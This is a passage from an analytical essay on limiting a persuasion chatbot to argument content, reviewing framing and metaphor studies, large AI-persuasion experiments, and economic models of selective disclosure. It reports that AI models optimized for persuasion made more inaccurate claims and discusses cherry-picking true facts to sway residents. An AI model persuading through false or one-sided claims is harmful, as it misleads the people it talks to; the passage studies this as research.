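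A rule cannot ban all framing and still let a system select arguments, because choosing one argument over another is itself a form of emphasis. The rule could ban equivalence framing and the emphasis that comes from headlines, repetition or extra length, while allowing the emphasis that comes from selection. Eliminating that too would require showing everyone all forty arguments, which would leave the system nothing to optimize.

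Emphasis framing can change people's minds without telling them anything new. The students, for example, presumably knew about free speech already. A critic might say this justifies a ban, but reminding someone of a consideration that she accepts and has overlooked is a normal part of arguing, and it would be odd if a chatbot giving advice could mention only unfamiliar facts.

The difficulty is greatest with what psychologists call moral reframing. Feinberg and Willer found that American conservatives became more supportive of same-sex marriage when a message described same-sex couples as "proud and patriotic Americans". Liberals became more supportive of military spending when a message presented the armed forces as a way for disadvantaged people to overcome poverty and inequality. Despite the name, these messages make new arguments, and each could be false even if the usual arguments for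 the same policy were true. A content-only restriction that allows tailoring would let the chatbot find out each resident's moral outlook and supply reasons to match. The restriction may therefore leave more political spin in place than some people expect.

### What survives a neutral paraphrase

A more practical test is to have an editor with no stake in the matter restate the message as plainly as possible, and to count whatever remains as content. This test needs no theory of meaning, and a second language model could apply it to thousands of messages.

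An editor can replace some loaded terms without changing the claim. Flusberg and colleagues describe a study in which Americans rated their feelings toward people living in the country without authorization. The ratings were colder when the question used "illegal aliens", "illegal immigrants" or "undocumented aliens" than when it used "undocumented immigrants" or "noncitizens". "Undocumented aliens" and "undocumented immigrants" differ mainly in tone and describe more or less the same people, so an editor could replace either with the other. But "noncitizens" also covers people who live in the country legally, and "illegal" states that someone has broken the law, so replacing one of those terms with the other would change the claim.

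Metaphors are harder to separate from arguments, because a metaphor can contain a small argument. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a report on rising crime in the fictional city of Addison. Half read that crime was "a wild beast preying on" the city, and the rest read that it was "a virus infecting" the city, with the same crime statistics in both versions. When the researchers asked what Addison should do, 74% of the suggestions in the beast group were for enforcement, such as more police or prisons, compared with 56% in the virus group. Most students said the statistics had influenced them, and only 15 named the metaphor.

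In an online version that changed only a single word, the figures were 71% and 54%. There was no difference between people who gave a synonym for "beast" and people who gave one for "virus" before reading a report without the metaphor. The metaphor also affected which aspect of the problem people wanted to investigate, but not when it came in the last sentence. This suggests the metaphor works by shaping how people understand what comes after it.

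Thibodeau and Boroditsky also asked 28 other people how to deal with a literal beast or virus loose in a city. They all wanted to capture, cage or kill the beast, and to trace the virus to its source and prevent its spread. Describing crime as a virus therefore implies an argument, roughly that crime spreads like a disease, so the city should treat its causes. An editor who deletes the metaphor loses this argument. If the analogy is supposed to support the conclusion, it is better to write the argument out so that readers can object to it.

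Researchers disagree about how much metaphors matter. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, ran four follow-up experiments with a third version of the report, "Crime is a problem", and found no effect of metaphor in any of them. In the largest, with 1,026 people, average support for enforcement on a scale from 0 to 2 was 1.05 for the beast version, 1.09 for the virus version and 1.10 for the problem version. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015) that opinions about crime had shifted since their first study, as had people's understanding of one of the possible answers. They also reanalysed another laboratory's data and found a metaphor effect after allowing for current attitudes.

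The effect may well be real, but if it depends on how researchers classify one answer, it is probably not large. The meta-analyses that Flusberg and colleagues review also found small effects, with average correlations of 0.07 and 0.09 between metaphor and persuasion. However, one meta-analysis found a correlation of 0.42 for studies that used a single new metaphor early in a message on a familiar subject, and a chatbot trained on persuasion results would learn to use metaphors like these rather than average ones.

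Steen and colleagues also show how hard neutral paraphrase is. They suspected that other metaphors in the report were reinforcing the descriptions of crime as a beast or a virus, so they wrote a version without them. "Ravaging" became "with disastrous effects on", and "succumbed to crime" became a statement that crime had "increased at an alarming rate". The new phrases are more literal but still emotive. And where the original said that the city once had "no obvious vulnerabilities", the new version said that it had "no risks of decline", a much bolder claim. If careful researchers made this mistake in five sentences, an editor with forty arguments or a language model with forty thousand messages will make the same kind of mistake.

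### Relevance to the conclusion

One could also define content as whatever bears on whether the conclusion is true. This definition comes closest to the purpose of the restriction, and to the Athenian rule against speaking outside the subject. It rightly includes the comparison between buses and cars in the bridge example, since that comparison clearly matters, and it excludes the personal greeting, which has nothing to do with whether the charge is a good idea.

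But people who disagree about a policy often disagree about what is relevant to it. Two residents might disagree about whether it matters that the charge would take a larger share of a hospital cleaner's wages than of a surgeon's, and they would then draw the line in different places. Relevance also comes in degrees, and a message can be more or less persuasive than the relevance of its content warrants.

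A vivid true story about a six-year-old who went to hospital with asthma is weak evidence of how many children traffic harms, because it is one case in a whole city and the council chose it for its effect. It is much better evidence of what an asthma attack does to a family. So the story has some content, but a reader may give it far more weight than it deserves. Stories don't always persuade better than figures, though: Flusberg and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of health messages in which stories were slightly better at changing what people intended to do, while statistics were slightly better at changing beliefs and attitudes. If the council keeps the story, it can add how many children went to hospital in total, so that the reader can see how typical the case is.

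Emotion raises a similar question. Some emotions fit the facts, although Aristotle objected to rousing a judge's anger. If exhaust is putting children in hospital, alarm is reasonable, and someone who reads the figures and feels nothing has arguably not understood them. In the research that Flusberg and colleagues review, appeals to fear change attitudes and behaviour fairly reliably, whereas appeals to anger have less consistent effects.

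A rough test is whether a plain statement would produce the same feeling. "Thirty-one children went to hospital" is upsetting in almost any prose, so that feeling comes from the content and the restriction can leave it alone. If adding "gasping" makes it more upsetting, the extra comes from delivery. But a developer who makes the wording too clinical, as in "Thirty-one paediatric respiratory admissions", may suppress a reaction that the facts deserve. Nobody can measure the right amount of alarm, and supporters and opponents of the charge would disagree about it. The restricted chatbot can also learn to pick whichever plain facts are most upsetting.

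### Whether any delivery is neutral

Flusberg and colleagues argue that framing is unavoidable, because every message has to take some form. Several findings they review suggest that the council's flat prose would have effects of its own. People tend to be more persuaded by text that is easy to read and less persuaded by speakers who hesitate and hedge. In one study, readers judged scientific results more important when the report used the general present tense ("group discussion improves lie detection") than the past tense. Most people would call clear, confident prose in the present tense neutral, but it is also fairly persuasive.

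A flat tone may also suggest something about the writer's attitude. Because it sounds like an official report, a resident might assume that the writer doesn't mind what she decides, when in this case the writer's employer minds very much and the chatbot is rewarded for changing her answer. Another resident might take the same tone as a sign that the council doesn't care about sick children.

Explanations can have an effect even when their tone makes little difference. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, had 320 people guess things such as whether a student would pass a course, with the help of an AI prediction. Some saw only the prediction, while others also saw an explanation that a language model had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations made people more likely to follow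 the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and no style made a meaningful difference to how accurate people's guesses were. The researchers also warn that it is hard to write texts that differ only in how persuasive they are, and their extreme version ended up with exaggerated and manipulative language.

A style can affect readers a great deal and still be neutral between the two sides of a question, and that neutrality is what matters most here. The council could test it by asking opponents of the charge whether they would be happy to put their own arguments in the same style. It would help to agree on the style before anyone knows which side the chatbot will take.

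Some styles would fail such a test. Official prose favours whatever the officials are proposing, and personal stories favour the side with identifiable victims. Even a plain style full of figures is not quite fair, because there are measurements of cleaner air but not of the loss of a pensioner's Saturday trip into town. So neutrality between sides is also a matter of degree. Although no style is perfectly neutral, one that both sides would accept is still clearly better than one that only the council would choose.

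### One argument, rewritten

Suppose the library contains this argument, in which all the details are imaginary:

> Every morning, commuters pump poison into Mill Street. Amina, who is six, has gone to hospital twice this winter, gasping for breath. For just £5 a day, we can give our children their air back.

An editor could turn it into plain prose in nine steps.

| Change | What it alters |
|---|---|
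| 1. Move the price to the beginning | Delivery. The claims are the same. |
| 2. "£5 a day" becomes "£25 for a five-day week" | Delivery. The two are arithmetically equivalent. |
| 3. Delete "just" | Both. The sentence loses a nudge, but also an implied claim that the price is low. |
| 4. "Commuters pump poison into Mill Street" becomes "cars on Mill Street emit nitrogen dioxide, which can make asthma worse" | Both. The tone is calmer and the claim is now specific enough to check. |
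| 5. "Amina, who is six," becomes "one six-year-old" | Delivery, in effect. The name has no bearing on the charge, although strictly the truth conditions have changed. |
| 6. "Gasping for breath" becomes "with asthma" | Both. An image goes and a diagnosis arrives. |
| 7. "Give our children their air back" becomes "cut nitrogen dioxide on the street by an estimated 12%" | Both. The metaphor suggested clean air, and the forecast is much more modest. |
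| 8. Add that 31 children from the district have gone to hospital with asthma this winter | Content. |
| 9. Add that the council doesn't know how many of these cases traffic caused | Content. It rules out something that the original only implied. |

The result is:

> The charge would cost £25 for a five-day week. Cars on Mill Street emit nitrogen dioxide, which can make asthma worse. One six-year-old has gone to hospital twice this winter with asthma, and 31 children from the district have gone in total. The council does not know how many of these cases traffic caused. It estimates that the charge would cut nitrogen dioxide on the street by 12%.

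Four of the nine changes alter both content and delivery, including those that most affect the tone. To remove "poison", the editor has to decide what it was supposed to mean and then check whether that is true. This process is useful because if the staff can't find a claim to replace a phrase, the phrase was only delivery and they can cut it.

So there is no exact line between an argument and its wording, and each of the four tests draws it in a slightly different place. Whether that matters depends on how the developer builds the system. With a library, people settle the doubtful cases once, before training, and the chatbot never chooses between "poison" and "nitrogen dioxide". The staff should fix whatever they are unsure about, because fixing some content by mistake makes the chatbot only slightly less flexible, whereas the chatbot will learn in training to use any element of delivery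 they leave free. Where a supporter and an opponent of the charge can't agree on a wording, each can write one and the website can show either at random.

When a model writes its own sentences, the distinction between an argument and its wording has to be much more precise, because an automatic check would have to apply it to every reply.

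## How much of AI persuasion comes from content

Before adopting the restriction, the council might ask how much persuasive power its chatbot would lose. In the notation used earlier, the share it would keep is

R = max E[Δ(c, d₀, x)] over c, divided by max E[Δ(c, d, x)] over both c and d

Suppose four random arguments in flat prose raise residents' support by 4 points. The best four in the same prose raise it by 7, and the best four with the best delivery raise it by 9. R is then 7/9, or 78%. But optimization adds 5 of those 9 points, and the restriction keeps 3 of the 5, or 60%. The 78% figure is more relevant to someone worried about how far the chatbot can sway residents, and the 60% figure to someone worried about optimization in particular.

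To measure either figure directly, an experimenter would have to optimize the arguments twice, once with delivery fixed and once with delivery free to vary. The large experiments on AI persuasion had other purposes, and most of the factors they varied change arguments and wording together, so they allow only a rough estimate.

### Eight strategies and 707 issues

The biggest experiments are in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 UK adults took part, and 19 language models argued with them about 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of two to ten turns. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference between their final ratings and those of a control group who had no persuasive conversation.

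They randomized which model people talked to, whether it had extra training in persuasion, whether it received personal information about them, and which of eight strategies its prompt described. The last column of this table sorts the strategies into content and delivery.

| Strategy | What the prompt asked for | What it mainly changes |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Plenty of facts and evidence | Content, and probably length |
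| Norms | Showing that other people agree, especially similar or important ones | Content |
| Moral reframing | Appeals to the listener's own moral values | Content, tailored to the listener |
| Storytelling | Personal experiences and compelling narratives | Both |
| Debate | Rhetorical techniques from debates in the UK Parliament | Both |
| Deep canvassing | Drawing out the listener's views before arguing | Delivery, mostly order |
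| Mega | Any mixture of the above | Both |
| Basic | Being as persuasive as possible | Both |

The information prompt worked best, with an average effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic prompt. No other strategy beat the basic prompt by more than 1.4 points. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did significantly worse than the basic prompt.

The 2.3-point difference doesn't separate the effect of content from that of delivery, because none of the prompts changes delivery alone, and one of the two that failed, moral reframing, is a way of choosing reasons. The information prompt may also have made the models sound more expert. It is safer to conclude that models persuade better when told to use facts than when told to use techniques from psychology. Even that may depend on the models, since those of early 2025 may have been bad at canvassing.

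Extra training helped in some cases. Fine-tuning open models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations made almost no difference. The reward model described earlier, with at least 12 replies to choose from at each turn, added 2.3 points to the 7.3 that open models achieved without it, but only 0.6 points to the 9.8 that commercial models achieved. OpenAI's own training, whose details are secret, made a bigger difference. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, though the two were probably the same size. By comparison, the researchers estimate that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add 1.6 points.

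### More facts, more persuasion

The researchers attribute many of these differences to information density, the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation. GPT-4o counted the claims, and its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers. Strategies that produced more claims also persuaded more people. The correlation was 0.77, and each extra claim was associated with an average gain of 0.3 points. With the information prompt, the March version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, versus fewer than 10 with the other prompts. Density explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions, and 75% for models that had their developers' own training.

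The researchers assigned prompts at random, so the 2.3-point advantage of the information prompt is a causal effect, but they did not randomize the number of claims. Concluding that each claim adds 0.3 points requires assuming that a prompt affects people only through the number of claims, and a prompt that asks for evidence surely changes other things too, such as how long and how confident the replies are. With only eight prompts, the correlation is also very uncertain (95% interval 0.09 to 0.99).

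The 75% describes differences between conditions, so it doesn't mean that three quarters of the persuasion came from facts. If every model wrote in the same polite and fluent way, that style could have added several points to each model's persuasive effect without explaining why one did better than another.

The reward model is the closest match in these experiments to the council's chatbot, because it selects messages purely for their effect. With open models, it increased the number of claims by 1.15 per conversation. At 0.3 points per claim, that accounts for about 0.35 of the 2.3 points it added. This calculation is rough, since an extra claim may add more when a model makes few claims. Still, most of the gain seems to have come from better-chosen claims or better ways of presenting them, rather than from more claims. The content-only restriction would allow better-chosen claims but prevent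 better presentation, and these averages don't show which produced the gain.

The more persuasive methods tended to be less accurate. A version of GPT-4o with web search checked 466,769 claims and rated 81% accurate. But when the prompt asked for information, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62% for the March version of GPT-4o, and from 70% to 56% for GPT-4.5 in one of the experiments. The reward model also made open models about 2 percentage points less accurate. In the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training, the average effect was 15.9 points and 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

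False claims seem to have been a side effect of this persuasiveness, not its cause. Telling one model to use fabricated information did not make it more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. A library of checked arguments would prevent most false claims. Experiments with persuaders limited to true claims are the proper test of how much this would reduce persuasiveness.

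### Taking the facts away

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, reports a second group of experiments, published in *Nature* in December 2025. Chatbots argued for candidates in the American, Canadian and Polish elections of 2024 and 2025. According to the referees' reports on the manuscript, the main American result was that, among 2,306 people, one conversation shifted preferences between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump by about 3 points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of the shift remained after 41 days.

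The researchers first looked for successful strategies by labelling those the chatbot used and checking which ones went with larger shifts. Two referees, Alessandro Nai and Chiara Vargiu, objected that the list of 27 strategies mixed content with form. For example, a chatbot can answer an objection in advance either politely or rudely, but the list treated politeness and answering objections as strategies of the same kind. They also pointed out that the researchers had instructed the chatbots to be "subtle, positive, respectful, and fact-based", so it was unsurprising that they were polite and factual. Another referee complained that the evidence on strategies was only correlational.

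The later experiments answer that last complaint because the researchers randomly assigned some people a chatbot instructed to avoid facts and evidence. According to PsyPost, a psychology news site, this reduced the chatbot's persuasive power by more than half.

The results for voting intentions are less clear. After talking to the ordinary chatbot arguing for Pierre Poilievre, the Conservative candidate in Canada, people were 7.2 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for him. With the version that avoided facts, the increase was 2.5 points. But Lin and colleagues found no significant difference between the two versions for the Liberal, Mark Carney, or for either main Polish candidate.

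Content could still account for some of the persuasion that was left, because a chatbot that can't cite evidence can still give a weak reason, such as that a candidate cares about the same things as the voter. The loss of more than half therefore measures what facts contribute, and content as a whole probably contributes more. But avoiding facts may also make a chatbot sound evasive, so some of the loss may come from worse delivery.

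### Different presentation and similar arguments

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, come closer to varying delivery by itself. In May 2024, they had GPT-4 argue with Americans about immigration (1,862 people) and about teachers' personal views in the classroom (1,819 people). Apart from the controls, each person got one of four treatments:

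- a single generic message
- a single message written for that person, using their survey answers
- a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 argued directly
- a six-turn "motivational interview", a counselling method that helps people find their own reasons to change

All four treatments moved attitudes by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, and neither customization nor conversation had a clear advantage, although the researchers had expected each to work better than the one before it. They also checked that the treatments differed in presentation but made similar arguments.

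That is fairly good evidence that the format matters less than the arguments. It doesn't show whether emotional wording matters, because the researchers kept GPT-4's tone much the same throughout. Also, the experiments could reliably detect only differences of 2 points or more. The whole effect is about 3 points, so a format that works 40% better than another could easily go unnoticed.

Conversation did increase persuasion in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. A 200-word message from GPT-4o moved people by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them 2.9 points more. With GPT-4.5, the message moved people by 6.9 points and the conversation moved them 3.6 points more. Perhaps conversation helps mainly when it brings in more arguments, which it apparently didn't do in Argyle and colleagues' experiments. This is only a guess, because the models also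 differed between the papers.

### What a personal profile adds

*Levers* tested three ways of personalizing a model's messages. The simplest was to give the model the person's initial rating and written explanation of it. Later experiments also used information such as age, education and party in training models and choosing replies. On average, personalization added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, and no method added more than one point.

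Models without a profile could still read whatever the person typed, so this measures what a profile adds to an ordinary conversation. It also combines the effects of tailored arguments and tailored wording. If together they add less than half a point, it matters less than one might expect whether the restriction lets the council pick four arguments for each resident or requires the same four for everyone.

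Other studies have found larger benefits from personalization. The chatbot that asked meat eaters what they cared about did much better than one that ignored their answers. Argyle and colleagues mention work in which language models gained significantly from customizing their messages, and another study that used pretesting and machine learning to select messages for different demographic groups. In the Polish experiment, a chatbot arguing for Rafał Trzaskowski made his supporters 4.4 points more likely to say they would vote. Without personalization, the effect was 5.2 points smaller, which would be enough to eliminate it. But the personalized chatbot had no significant effect on turnout among supporters of his rival, Karol Nawrocki.

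Tailoring helped a lot in the example of drivers and bus riders because the two groups cared about opposite things. Its small average effect in the *Levers* experiments suggests that most political arguments work about equally well on most people. Tailoring may be more useful for decisions such as whether to eat meat, where people's motives are fewer and easier to ask about.

### AI against debating champions

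If facts are so persuasive, expert debaters should be good at persuading people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The researchers did not tell participants which partners were human. In the experiments on attitudes, the AI systems all used the information strategy and argued about ten British policy issues.

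The AI systems moved people by about 13 points, compared with 4.7 for ordinary crowd workers, 6.9 for professional canvassers, 7.2 for the best performers in a persuasion tournament and 8.3 for elite debaters. The debaters, four of them world champions, had chosen the issues themselves, done about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000.

Next, 43 of the debaters spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what the AI would have written at any point in their own past conversations. Afterwards they made 54% more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only about one point, which could be chance. The AI was still 4.1 points more persuasive.

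The coached debaters matched the AI, to within about 1.7 points either way, when the researchers restricted it to roughly the debaters' message length and speed. Debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took a minute and a half over each, while the unrestricted AI wrote 294 words in under a second. The restricted AI was 4.2 points less persuasive than the unrestricted one, a loss of roughly 30%.

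The slower AI made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. People's ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they learned from it both fell by about 12 points on a 100-point scale. Their ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation and how well they felt understood fell by about half as much.

Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the differences in persuasiveness. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no significant AI advantage over humans. As in the earlier experiments, this evidence is correlational, because the researchers randomized length and speed, which in turn changed the number of claims. The returns to additional claims also seem to diminish. The slower AI made 25 fewer claims and was 4.2 points less persuasive, a drop of about 0.17 points per claim, well below the earlier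 estimate of 0.3.

The study also has some evidence about delivery. The AI used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders, so forceful language doesn't explain its advantage. In 71% of the human conversations, persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than those that relied more on facts.

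### Volume and pace

The slower AI shows what happens when a developer fixes two elements of delivery, length and pace. But a 50-word limit also leaves room for fewer reasons, which is a change in content, so the 4.2 points can't be divided between delivery and content.

A different experiment could separate the effect of pace from the effect of the number of claims. One group would see 37 claims at once, and another would see the same claims spread over an hour. Any difference between them would come from pace, perhaps because a rapid stream of claims leaves people less time to think of objections. A third group would see 12 of the claims, padded to the length of all 37. Comparing it with the first group would show the effect of the number of claims when length stays the same.

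For the council, the limit it sets on length may matter more than anything it does about tone. The plain version of the Mill Street argument contains about six checkable claims. Four arguments like it would contain 24, twice as many as the slower AI made in a whole conversation. A chatbot can therefore be strictly content-only and still give people far more facts than a human canvasser would. (A separate rule on length and pace could prevent this.)

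### What these experiments leave out

All these conversations were typed, so the experiments excluded everything Aristotle called delivery. A voice assistant might gain more from delivery, though Hackenburg and colleagues cite recent studies in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text.

Persuasion also depends on what people believe about the speaker, which is separate from the arguments and their delivery. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. A short warning that the model was biased against their party made it 28% less persuasive. Knowing that a machine wrote a message seems to matter less. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, AI-written policy messages moved people by 9.7 points on average,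 and whether the label named an AI or a human as the author made no significant difference. Residents who know that the council wants the charge may discount what its chatbot says, even if its prose is flat.

The effects also fade. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 people, most of them about ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4.

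Facts may also matter less for what people do than for what they think. In the last of the 2026 experiments, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control group, they gave 21 pence more on average after talking to the AI and 7 pence more after talking to professional canvassers. The AI had instructions to give concrete facts about what donations achieve, which count as content. But its largest leads in people's ratings were for getting them to plan a donation and for building up from small commitments to larger ones. These techniques depend more on how the AI conducts the conversation than on the reasons it gives. The researchers also cite their earlier finding that conversations full of information are less effective at getting people to take political action. Restricting delivery might therefore reduce a fundraiser's persuasiveness more than the council's.

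### Two readings

Stafford (2025), in *Language models are persuasive*, treats the 2025 experiments as good news. Stafford argues that language models persuade people as anyone else does, by "citing evidence and making arguments", and that facts matter more than the tricks psychologists have studied. Stafford admits that political camps may compete to find or invent facts for their models, but expects people to stop trusting models that lie. If Stafford is right, the content-only restriction would make models only slightly less persuasive and might hardly be needed.

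Stafford also wrote that models are nowhere near "superhuman" persuasion. The 2026 experiments show this is no longer true for typed conversation, although much of the AI's lead comes from its speed.

A critic can use the same numbers to argue against the restriction. Personalization adds half a point, and asking a model to use psychological techniques can make it less persuasive, while asking it for facts adds more than two points. Fixing delivery therefore limits the weaker methods but leaves the strongest, supplying facts, unrestricted. People are also bad at noticing when the facts are wrong. In the 2026 experiments, the share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

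The disagreement depends partly on why extra claims persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible explanations, but their data don't show which is right. Each claim may persuade people a little more. A longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person. Or people may take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. The first two explanations fit Stafford's reading. In the third, the resident isn't responding to the reasons themselves, so the change of mind fails Mitchell and Douglas's third condition even though only content produced it.

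True and false claims were about equally persuasive, but this doesn't show that people weren't weighing them. Someone who can't check a claim during a 14-minute chat would treat true and false ones alike however carefully she weighed them. Psychologists expect opinions that people form without much thought to fade faster, so it slightly supports Stafford's view that the AI kept 14% of its effect and the human persuaders only 5%, though both remaining effects were small and uncertain.

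A better test would hold the number of arguments constant and change their quality. Suttle and Lillis (2026) use a similar design in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools*, with language models as the judges. They took 15 appeal cases that had divided real judges in the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Advocate models of varying ability argued each side, and the researchers measured how far the verdict depended on which model was arguing. They also examined legal content and rhetorical form separately, along with the number and variety of arguments. One of their ideas is to compare countries. A model probably knows American law best, so it should be hardest to sway on American cases. If it were easier to sway on them, it might be responding to the legal substance, which it can appreciate better there. Results for language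 models needn't hold for people, but they matter to a developer who trains a chatbot on simulated listeners.

For typed conversations about policy, R is probably well above one half if the fixed length is generous. Much of the effect disappears when researchers remove facts, changing the format has little effect while the arguments stay similar, and a profile of the listener adds almost nothing. It is much less clear how much of the extra gain from optimization would remain under the restriction, since the reward model's advantage came mostly from something other than the number of claims.

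A high R alone would not make Stafford's reading reassuring, because the council's chatbot would give residents information about only one position. In *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary on the 2025 experiments, Argyle writes that persuasion by the better argument works only if people can consider reliable information about many positions.

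## What a choice among true facts does to a careful listener

How much a resident is harmed by hearing only one side depends partly on how she reasons. In the best case, the speaker cannot lie, delivery is fixed, and the resident makes no mistakes in weighing what she hears. Economists have studied this case since the early 1980s.

### Three trials out of ten

Suppose a company has run ten trials of a drug. If the drug works, each trial has a 60% chance of coming out positive. If it doesn't, each has a 40% chance. The listener starts out thinking the drug is as likely to work as not. The company is allowed to show her three trials and picks three positive ones.

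By Bayes' rule, she should multiply her odds that the drug works by

P(what she sees | the drug works) / P(what she sees | the drug fails)

A naive listener treats the three trials as if nobody had picked them. Her likelihood ratio is 0.6³ / 0.4³ = 3.375, which moves her belief from 0.5 to 0.77.

A wary listener knows that there were ten trials and that the company picked the three it liked, so she learns only that at least three of the ten were positive. The chance of that is 98.8% if the drug works and 83.3% if it fails. The likelihood ratio is therefore only 1.19, and her belief that the drug works rises to 0.54.

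If she then learns that the other seven trials were negative, the ratio becomes (0.6³ × 0.4⁷) / (0.4³ × 0.6⁷), or about 0.2, and her belief falls to 0.16. The company told the truth, but its three results left the naive listener at 0.77 when the full record supports 0.16.

The company has not fooled the wary listener, since 54% of the drugs that come with three positive trials work, but she has learned very little. If she has to guess whether a drug works, she will be wrong 42% of the time, compared with 35% if she saw three trials picked at random and 27% if she saw all ten. The more trials the company has to choose from, the less she learns from its choice. Three positive trials chosen from five would move her probability that the drug works to 0.68, but three chosen from twenty would leave it at 0.50.

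She learns much more when the company can't find three positives. If it shows only two, she can infer that the other eight were negative, and her belief drops to 0.08.

A listener can sometimes check an argument without knowing who picked it or why, which makes arguments somewhat different from trials. If the council's figures show that buses carry more people over the bridge than cars do, the comparison is correct no matter how many others the council rejected. Selection matters more when a claim is one example from many. The force of "Traffic fell by 15% in another city" depends on how many cities have tried a charge and what happened in the rest.

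### When picked evidence is better than random evidence

Selection can also help a careful listener. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which a sender sees an urn's color, red or yellow, and some balls drawn from it. Each ball has a letter from A to D. In the red urn 45% of the balls are As, and in the yellow urn 10% are. The sender earns more the more confident the receiver is that the urn is red. He can show her up to three balls but can't fake them.

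The correlation between the urn's colour and the receiver's guess measures how much she learns. In theory, it is 0.70 when the sender has only three balls, rises to 0.85 when he picks from ten, and falls to 0.24 when he picks from fifty.

Ten draws include three or more As 90% of the time from the red urn but only 7% of the time from the yellow urn, so asking for the best three of ten is a good test of the urn. With fifty draws, even the yellow urn yields at least three As 89% of the time, so almost any sender can pass. The drug company is already close to that position with ten trials, because it can easily find three positives whether or not the drug works.

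Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2017), in *Strategic Sample Selection*, prove a related result for measurements on a continuous scale. They compare an evaluator who sees one random reading with an evaluator who sees the highest of several and knows how many there were. The highest reading is always more useful than the random one if the errors in the readings follow a normal distribution, and always less useful if they follow an exponential distribution.

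They also show that an evaluator tends to do worse when she is unsure how much selection has taken place. Suppose the wary listener thinks the drug company is equally likely to have run three trials or ten. Three positives then move her to 0.57. That is too high if there were ten trials and much too low if there were three, so she trusts an honest company with a perfect record too little because other companies report selectively.

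In practice, human senders were more informative than the theory predicts. Farina and colleagues had 414 students play the urn game and calculated what an ideal Bayesian receiver would have learned from the senders' actual choices. When senders could show three balls out of fifty, the correlation was 0.39, although the theory predicted 0.22 for the balls they drew. When they could show one out of fifty, it was 0.38 and the prediction was 0.06. (Real receivers fell short of the ideal one, because they corrected too little for selection.)

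Much of the difference came from a minority whom the researchers call "deception averse", who made up 17% of senders in the three-out-of-fifty game. They showed their best balls when the urn was red but mostly didn't when it was yellow, even though holding back cost them money. A chatbot trained only on ratings would probably lose any such restraint, because restraint lowers its reward.

### Apples in a box

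If the drug company could show all ten trials, a careful listener would learn everything. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains why, using the example of a box that holds between 0 and 100 apples. The seller knows the number and can put any true label on the box, including a vague one, or no label.

A seller with 100 apples, the most a box can hold, will label the box. Buyers can then conclude that a blank box holds at most 99, so a seller with 99 has a reason to label his too, and the same goes for 98 and every number below. Buyers therefore take "at least six apples" to mean exactly six and assume that a blank box is empty. Economists call this unravelling, and because of it even a monopolist with a poor product gains nothing by being vague.

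*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) proves the same thing for a salesman who has N pieces of data about a product. The salesman can always report everything, so whatever he reports instead must bring in at least as much. But a buyer with correct expectations doesn't overestimate quality on average, so the salesman can't do better on average than he would by reporting everything. Since he also never does worse, he must do exactly as well every time. The buyer has therefore learned everything relevant to her decision.

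The argument that a listener can protect herself by assuming the worst about anything the speaker leaves out depends on conditions that a conversation with a chatbot rarely meets. Where those conditions do hold, the same argument implies that a law against lying would make disclosure duties unnecessary.

One condition is that the speaker has room to report everything. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only k of the N items. The salesman then reports the k most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst she has seen. The drug company is in the salesman's position, but here the assumption doesn't help the listener. The three trials it reported were all positive, and the others could have had any result and still be no better than positive.

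The listener also has to know what evidence the speaker holds. Grossman's buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. Milgrom's buyer can in effect verify the seller's statement "I have reported everything I know". Milgrom suggests dropping this assumption in future work by making N, the number of facts the seller holds, random and impossible to verify.

Suppose a resident doesn't know whether the council has studied how the charge would affect shops, and there is a 50% chance that it has. If a study exists, it is equally likely to be good or bad news for the charge. The council publishes a good study and withholds a bad one. When the resident hears nothing about shops, the chance that the council is hiding a bad study is 0.25 / 0.75, or one third. She would be wrong to assume the worst, because two silent councils in three have no study to hide. A council with a bad study therefore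 does better by staying silent than by publishing it, and the unravelling stops.

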